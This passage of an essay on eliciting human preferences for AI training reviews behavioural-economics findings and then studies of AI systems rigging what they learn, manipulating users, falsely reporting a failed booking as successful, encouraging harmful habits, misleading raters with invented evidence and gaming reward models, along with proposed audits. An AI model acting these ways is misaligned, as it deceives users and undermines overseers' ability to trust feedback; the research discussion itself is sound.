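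Slovic's main evidence comes from preference reversals like those he and Lichtenstein found with safe bets and long shots. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced 90% of reversals to a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and 10% to circular preferences. Most often, people set a price for the long shot and then preferred that amount of cash to the bet.

If naming a price draws people's attention to the money on offer, as Slovic thinks, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. When researchers offered cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash, the rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occurred when the payments were certain. In one experiment, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

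This is good evidence that the method affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that people had no ranking beforehand, because someone with a fixed ranking would also contradict herself if setting a price led her to overstate the value of large prizes.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two wines. Students first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, with some chance of having to buy the item. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and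 the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a better one. She is first asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, and happens to say yes. To be consistent, she must then price both wines at $25 or more, with the better one higher. Her answers will look as if they came from settled values, although a different first question could have produced a different, equally orderly set.

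The students may not have known what keyboards were worth to them. To rule this out, the team played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people before asking what payment they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Everyone had heard the tone and faced the same random prices, so differences in information or in the payment rule can't explain the gap.

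In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little anchoring in the prices people gave for ordinary goods. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the tone experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. How far an arbitrary number typically moves people's prices is therefore uncertain. Whatever the size of the effect, consistent answers don't prove that a preference existed before the first question.

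That matters for prices like those Whitfill and Slocum collected. If a rater's first price is arbitrary and the rest follow from it, a model trained on some of her prices may still predict the others well. A developer could check for this dependence by randomly varying the first amount each rater considers. If raters who start at 6 price everything higher than raters who start at 2, but both groups rank the improvements in the same order, the order is more trustworthy than the amounts.

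### No view at all

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether government should leave electricity and housing to private business, answers given four years apart were correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over four years. Converse concluded that a minority held fixed views and the rest had only non-attitudes and answered more or less at random.

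Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that stable attitudes combined with error-prone questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose people's answers in any two interviews match 70% of the time, however far apart the interviews are. This could happen if 40% of people have fixed views and the other 60% answer at random, or if everyone has a fixed view and reports it correctly 82% of the time. More interviews would help distinguish these explanations. Over eight interviews, about 40% of people would give the same answer every time under the first explanation, but only about 20% would under the second.

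Repeats of this kind are better evidence of non-attitudes than a judgement about which topics people could plausibly have views on. Ghafouri and colleagues relied on such a judgement.

### Changing an answer on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students to choose between lotteries and paid them for one choice drawn at random. In one question, a lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the alternative paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. When the same questions were repeated far apart, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one. The researchers then told students that each question would appear three times in a row, and 71% still changed at least one answer. Nearly all the changes came on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

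Forgetting can't explain a change of answer seconds later. In a questionnaire, most of the students who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. But only one choice counted, so choosing A twice and B once gave a two-thirds chance of playing A. Under expected utility theory, that can't be better than always choosing the preferred lottery. The students either had preferences that violate the theory or applied a sensible rule about spreading risks where it didn't help. Still, 29% of the students paid a token worth five cents at least once to let a computerised coin decide.

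Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes a person's tastes do not change between consecutive repetitions. If a new random error arises each time, ordinary noise could produce the same changes in answers. Announcing the repetitions may also suggest to students that the experimenter expects different answers.

*Deliberately Stochastic*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, derives another way to distinguish random utility from deliberate mixing. In a random utility model, adding a third option can never make people choose an existing option more often, but someone who mixes on purpose may do so when the new option complements the existing one.

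Newer experiments suggest that deliberate mixing explains little of the usual inconsistency in people's choices. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) point out that the hard questions in the original study also had the lotteries closest in value. They had 103 students choose from each of 37 pairs of lotteries four times, with other questions in between. For each pair, the students later picked an urn that set the chance of getting one lottery rather than the other at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. When the lotteries were close in value, students were less consistent and also chose to mix more often.

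If students had been mixing on purpose all along, their earlier choices should match the mixtures they later picked. The proportions matched in 15% of the 945 cases where a student picked a mixture rather than a single lottery. Exact matching is a strict test, because even a student who chose at random with the right odds each time would match only about 41% of the time. But in 61% of the cases the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times, which would happen only about 25% of the time if they had chosen at random with those odds.

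In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested whether people like the mixtures they make. After participants built a mixture of two lotteries, Adeney offered them a choice between that mixture and one of the original lotteries. Anyone who made the mixture because they liked it best should then choose it outright. In the main version, 15% of usable cases fit that pattern, slightly fewer than random answers would produce. About 76% fit noisy choice, in which people lean towards the same lottery both times. But random answers would also fit noisy choice 60–69% of the time, so the results are stronger evidence against a taste for mixing than in favour of noisy choice.

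Other researchers still see signs of planning. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli tracked participants' mouse movements and found that 65% changed an answer when the same question was repeated in a row. The mouse took a much straighter path after the first of the repeated choices, as if people were carrying out a plan, but familiarity with the lotteries could have the same effect. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) link inconsistency to conflicts between eye-catching features, such as the chances of the most extreme prizes, rather than to difficulty.

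People seem to mix their answers on purpose when an experiment draws attention to the possibility. A rater who sees the boiler pair again weeks later has little reason to do so, so a developer should consider noise or a constructed preference before deliberate mixing.

### Choices that raters don't recognise

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

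*Aligning to Illusions* extends the test to AI text. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses and, for half of the pairs, justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response labeled as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine people objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of a swapped answer that called Lucifer a planet.

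Missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice was unstable. A rater can forget which of two unfamiliar texts she picked and still pick the same one tomorrow. She may also notice the swap and say nothing. In 69 of the unreported swaps, the rater's written reasons fit the response she had really chosen, in 42 they fit the substitute, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. Of the 111 that fit one of the responses, 62% fit the original. That suggests many raters still had their reasons in mind, although language models did most of the sorting.

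Repeating the same pairs later would give a better answer, but the study did not include this. If people who miss swaps usually repeat their choices on unswapped pairs, their preferences were stable and they forgot or ignored what they had clicked. If they switch mainly on swapped pairs, the swap itself changed their preference. Earlier work with faces found that swaps did affect later choices, which shows that preferences can change after a swap but not that people lacked them before it.

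The 91% also does not mean that most training labels are wrong, because a company records the rater's click, which in this experiment came before the swap.

In a similar test, fifteen language models judged pairs of responses. Each model chose one response and gave reasons, and the experimenter then referred to the other response as the model's choice. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4–33%. These rates are not comparable with the human result because the models could reread their earlier answers. When the models first gave only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false statement.

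Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but called the other response much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. A judge's willingness to switch under pressure is weak evidence of whether its first verdict was random, and newer models may behave differently. But anyone who asks a model to confirm its verdicts should avoid hinting at a preferred answer.

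### What unstable labels do to a reward model

The same paper tests the effect of wrong training labels by flipping some labels in a public dataset and training reward models on the result. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses for a small model, and flipping 33% halved it for a larger one. Accuracy barely changed; with 10% of labels flipped, the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

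The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this effect, which *Aligning to Illusions* presents as hidden damage. If x beats y 90% of the time, the gap between them is 2.2 in log-odds. If 16% of the labels then flip at random, x wins 77% of the time and the gap is 1.2. The gap has nearly halved, but x is still ahead. Because random flips mostly shrink the scale of the scores in this way, accuracy should hardly suffer.

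Errors concentrated on close pairs are more worrying, because flipping the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest. But the experiment flipped every label in the chosen group. Raters with no preference would agree with the original label about half the time, so their answers should do less damage.

The paper also used its reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because such labels carry no information. Yet the reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. A developer therefore can't use those scores to check whether the labels contained real preferences.

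### Whether a rational agent lies underneath

Many economists deal with inconsistency by purifying preferences, which means correcting choices for errors and treating what remains as the person's real preferences. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. People's choices change with features that seem irrelevant, such as which dish a cafeteria puts at the front.
2. These changes are errors, caused by limited attention, information, reasoning or self-control.
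3. Without those errors, each person's choices would follow one consistent ranking.
4. A policy, or an AI system, should serve that ranking.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden accepted in 2016 that choices change in this way, but denied that removing errors would uncover a consistent ranking. They argued that economists were imagining a rational agent trapped inside a fallible person, with no psychological theory to explain where that agent's preferences came from. A customer with perfect attention, information and self-control might still feel like cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, without making any mistake in reasoning that could be corrected.

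The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent, because economists can treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them and discount choices that rest on plain mistakes. This works in clear cases. If a rater overlooks the carbon monoxide warning, her choice of the other answer is poor evidence of what is good for her. The approach helps less when she wavers between longer and shorter answers, because identifying the mistaken choice would require an independent idea of what is good for her.

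The economist Charles Plott defended stable preferences differently in 1996, with what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people may choose impulsively at first, but they learn what they want through practice, feedback and real consequences. Slovic mentions two experiments that fit this view, in which preference reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people could also learn from penalties to be consistent without learning what they want.

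If people are discovering a preference, they should reach the same answer regardless of where they start. Ariely and colleagues report that anchors did not lose their influence with experience, which is evidence against Plott's view that people discover their preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva also reject discovery, because most of their students were still changing answers late in the session. Their objection is weaker, since the students had no feedback to learn from.

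Infante and colleagues seem right that nothing guarantees a consistent ranking. A developer can investigate whether one exists for a particular question. She could give two groups of raters different starting points and let both use the answers they choose, for example to carry out a repair. Purification has a preference to recover if the two groups' choices converge, but not if each group stays near its starting point.

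### Aiming at something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all, even stable ones. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their account, people evaluate options by separate standards, such as helpfulness and honesty, then weigh those evaluations where they can before deciding. A comparison records only the decision, so it doesn't show how the rater would judge a new kind of answer.

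Sometimes a person can't reach a preference by weighing the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

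They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, agreed by the people it affects. For example, a good adviser on boilers would mention carbon monoxide even if most raters skip the warning. This avoids treating every click as an instruction, but someone still has to ask people what a good adviser does, and their answers may also be noisy or depend on wording. Those answers could be more stable than choices between two texts. A developer could test this by asking the same people both kinds of question more than once.

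### What to record

If the same option wins under every reasonable version of a question, the developer can record a preference for that option, along with how often it won. If different options win reliably under different versions, she should record both results and their contexts, because averaging them into a tie would discard two clear answers.

When the price someone gives depends on the starting point, a range describes their preference better than a single figure. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, developed a way to elicit such a range with real payments. Participants compared a bet with various sure amounts. For each amount, they could pay 0.10 yuan to choose for themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. The range consists of the amounts for which they let the computer pick. Someone who cares only about average winnings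 would let the computer pick when the sure amount is within 0.20 yuan of the bet's average payout, above or below, which gives a range 0.40 yuan wide. A much wider range suggests real uncertainty.

The record should also include the method of questioning, because Shi and colleagues found that people's uncertainty differed between choosing and pricing. It should include direct comparisons as well, because the ranges for the two wines overlap even though the buyer would always value the better one more.

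If answers stay close to an even split under every version, the developer might record no preference. She can let raters skip, as Adeney did, though many people will answer anyway, even when they have no view. An even split may also mean that the rater values the two options equally. Slightly improving one option can help the developer check this. Suppose a rater splits evenly between the short and thorough answers, and reliably prefers a corrected version of the short one to the original. If the rater values the two original answers equally, she should usually choose the corrected version over the thorough one. If she still splits evenly, she may be unable to rank them, or the correction may be harder to notice beside a very different text. The developer can rule out the second explanation by pointing out the correction before the rater chooses.

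## What changes when an AI system asks the questions

Pointing out a correction before a rater chooses also steers her attention. This does little harm in a laboratory, because the experimenter usually gains nothing from one answer over another and participants can judge the stimuli for themselves. When an AI system words the questions and a developer trains it, or another system, on the replies, the questioner may benefit from a particular answer, and raters may be unable to judge the material for themselves.

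### A questioner with a stake in the answer

Suppose a system asks raters to choose between the two boiler answers, and the developer rewards it for predicting their choices. With neutral wording, 60% choose the thorough answer, so predicting that answer is right 60% of the time. If the system instead asks whether they would rather have the answer that could save their life, 95% choose the thorough one, and the same prediction is right 95% of the time. Training will therefore favour the leading question, even though the developer didn't intend it.

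The leading question also provides much less information than the neutral one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the thorough answer and everyone answers the neutral question truthfully. Each reply provides an average of 0.97 bits of information about that rater's preference. If the leading wording causes 35 of every 40 raters who prefer the short answer to choose the thorough one, the average falls to 0.07 bits. A system that chose questions by expected information gain would avoid the leading version only if its model of the rater allowed for the effect of wording.

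*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In the main example, a child adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick the goal with the higher reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it learns, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. The child's learning process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would reveal their shared view.

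An agent can also cheat without shifting the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black at chess, and it earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, but the agent can now earn the reward by losing, which is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a simulated version of the career example, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. As long as it hadn't asked, it counted the two careers as equally likely goals, so it went straight for the banker's money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but under the goal its parents would have given it, the reward was −0.1. A system that questions raters could similarly learn to avoid asking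 about safety warnings if the replies would make its later work harder.

Their remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned under a fixed policy, such as always asking the mother. For raters, this might be the answer each would have given if a person had asked a standard question. Nobody can observe that answer for a rater the system has already influenced, but a developer can estimate the group average by giving the standard question to a random subset of raters. The developer must also settle the rules in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

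### Preferences that the system can change

An AI system can change what a person wants, whereas a leading question may change only their reply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he rates the first step at −100, but he becomes a believer and rates each later step at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

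Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so rewards influence even more |
| Those at the start | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
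| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them to develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, with any influence forbidden | May leave the system able to do very little |
| Those at each moment, with no planning ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set they could come to have, each doing at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

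They compare ordinary RLHF to the second row, because a rater judges responses after reading them. Flattery or an air of authority in a response can therefore raise her rating of it. Periodically retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily help, because Bob the believer would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

### Models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model on users' approval. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In one task, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, simulated users asked for support with harmful habits, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even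 when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than lying.

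Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that training can find such rewards but doesn't measure how common they are. There is some evidence from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of messages. The version trained to give these reactions the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the assistant Claude gave more thumbs-ups than usual in conversations that could disempower them in ways they would regret. These users may have been misled, or may have wanted to defer to the AI.

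Training on raters' preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, though many researchers have blamed those preferences. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that this increased users' trust. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

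How much raters favour agreement also depends on who they are and what developers ask of them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In one dataset, raters chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the two figures were nearly equal. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while raters in a project designed to record diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets also contained different prompts and responses, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

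These findings suggest that ordinary preference data is less dangerous than many had assumed. They are weaker evidence about a system that developers repeatedly retrain on reactions to its latest messages, as Williams and colleagues did. A system that questions a rater at length also builds up a profile of that person, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

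### How far AI can move opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human typing speed and message length, the systems were no longer more persuasive than coached debaters, so much of their advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply.

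Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this covert persuasion had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

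For a developer, the covert result is reassuring about slow, lasting changes to political views, but less so about rating tasks. The subject may rarely have come up in eight weeks of ordinary chat, whereas a system that interviews raters brings up its subject every time. People also tend to have firmer views on economic policy than on two texts they have just read. And a rater answers within moments of reading the question, before any influence has had time to fade. If that answer goes into the training data, the reward model will be trained on it even if the rater would have answered differently a month later.

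### Answers that raters cannot check

A rater often can't check an AI system's answer in the time she has, whereas a laboratory participant comparing two lines can look at them again. When the rater can't check, her mistakes may favour answers that sound convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters misjudged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the model's choice and its argument, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. They were wrong 42.9% of the time before RLHF and 58.5% of the time after RLHF with a reward model that imitated human judgements, although the model's accuracy had barely changed. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.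 When raters judged computer programs instead, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Someone guessing between two answers is wrong half the time. With 250 questions, sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so an error rate of 58.5% is hard to explain by guessing. The arguments must have led raters towards wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and that its programs passed the simple tests raters tended to run.

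Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. If each rater independently has a 58.5% chance of being wrong on every question, the majority of a panel of five is wrong 66% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 is wrong 81% of the time. In practice, some questions mislead nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, but a larger panel still makes a wrong verdict more likely on the questions that most raters get wrong. Repeating the questions doesn't help either, because a rater misled by an argument may well give the same wrong answer a week later. Developers also can't rely on raters to notice that they have been misled. In the persuasion experiments, people were hardly any more likely to feel that an AI system or person had lied to them when more of the claims were inaccurate.

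Some comparisons depend on facts about the AI system that raters can't see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car can drive it without mistakes. In the paper's experiment, people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred, and simple prompts changed those beliefs. A system that describes its own abilities while asking for feedback could have the same effect.

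*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well each judgement is likely to match the rater's real preference. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method requires the developer to know which judgements are unreliable. Giving less weight to raters' judgements on technical questions reduces the effect of their mistakes but doesn't supply the right answer.

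### Raters' working conditions

Participants in most experiments work for about an hour under conditions the researcher controls, whereas raters may work for months, and some of them read disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could change which responses raters prefer, perhaps making them favour intensely comforting ones. They offer predictions and a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no measurements of raters. They also note that most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, not people who compare helpful answers.

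If stress changes which answers raters choose, collecting more labels may not remove the effect. Suppose rested raters choose the thorough answer 62% of the time and stressed raters choose it 38% of the time. If 70% of the labels come from stressed raters, the thorough answer is chosen about 45% of the time, however many labels the same workforce provides. Shared conditions can also correlate raters' errors, which makes each additional label less informative. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.01, 1,000 labels from different raters give about as much information as 91 independent ones.

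Adaptive questions would make stress or tiredness harder to detect, because they tend to get more difficult during a shift, which makes even a rested rater look less consistent. A developer could separate the effects of stress or tiredness from those of question difficulty by choosing a set of ordinary pairs in advance and showing each one at a random point in the shift.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

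A small error in a reward model used to train an AI system is a bigger problem than a small error in an economist's estimate of someone's taste for risk. Training pushes the system towards whatever responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Gao and colleagues, whose work Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, showed that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the real quality of responses.

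Suppose one response in 1,000 is useless but contains a trick that makes the reward model score it above every good response. In a test on random pairs of responses, the trick would appear in about 0.2% of pairs and hardly affect the model's measured accuracy. Now suppose the developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses generated | Chance that the trick wins |
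|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

Training is more efficient than this, because it makes successful responses more likely in the next round. In the Meta experiment, users often left hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. When Han and colleagues gave the hearts too much weight, the chatbot began closing its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model predicted past reactions accurately, but that did not make it a safe target for training. It had correctly learned that hearts and goodbyes go together, and its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

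When a trick works only on the reward model, people can spot the bad output and reject it. Wen and colleagues found a worse case, in which people were misled too. After they trained a programming model to pass each problem's two simplest tests, human raters who took no part in the training approved more of its incorrect programs.

### Safeguards

A developer can write a set of audit questions in advance and ask them in the same words each time. The system that conducts the interviews must not be able to choose or change these questions, or be rewarded based on the answers. The developer then compares the answers of raters the system has interviewed with those of a random group it hasn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 65% on one question, the developer needs about 1,500 raters in each group.

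This works poorly if the system influences only a few people. If it moves 2% of raters from 60% to 95% and does not affect the rest, the average rises by 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 77,000 raters per group. The developer would do better to look separately at the raters who seem most dependent on the system, and to read some of their conversations.

Randomising the wording limits the system's control over individual questions. People approve several versions of each question, the system picks the topic, and a random draw picks the version. But the system could still influence the answers through its choice of topics or raters. Using pre-approved questions also gives up much of the benefit of a language model that can follow up on what a rater has just said.

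The developer can also use separate systems to ask the questions and to score the interviews. For example, a second model could read each interview and predict the rater's answers to the audit questions, and the developer could reward the interviewer for the accuracy of those predictions. The interviewer would then gain nothing from making replies to its own questions predictable, but it would gain from changing the rater's mind, because a rater it has just persuaded is easy to predict. The developer could reduce this incentive by penalising the interviewer whenever its raters' average answers move away from those of the comparison group, though a penalty on averages would miss influences that push different raters in opposite directions. Using separate models also helps little if both tend to miss the same things.

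If a neutral questioner interviewed raters again after a few months, much of any temporary influence would have faded. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 85% of the AI systems' effect had gone by then. A second interview would not detect the kind of lasting change that Carroll and colleagues describe, because the converted Bob would give any questioner the same answer. Comparing him with people who had never used the system would show that his views had changed, but not whether the change was good for him.

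Some lasting changes in raters' preferences are welcome. A rater who learns about carbon monoxide during an interview may prefer thorough answers from then on. To test whether the information explains such a change, the developer could give another random group the same facts on a plain printed sheet, written by someone with no stake in the result. If those raters come to prefer thorough answers about as often, the facts alone are enough to produce the change. If they don't, something else in the interview probably changed the first group's preferences.
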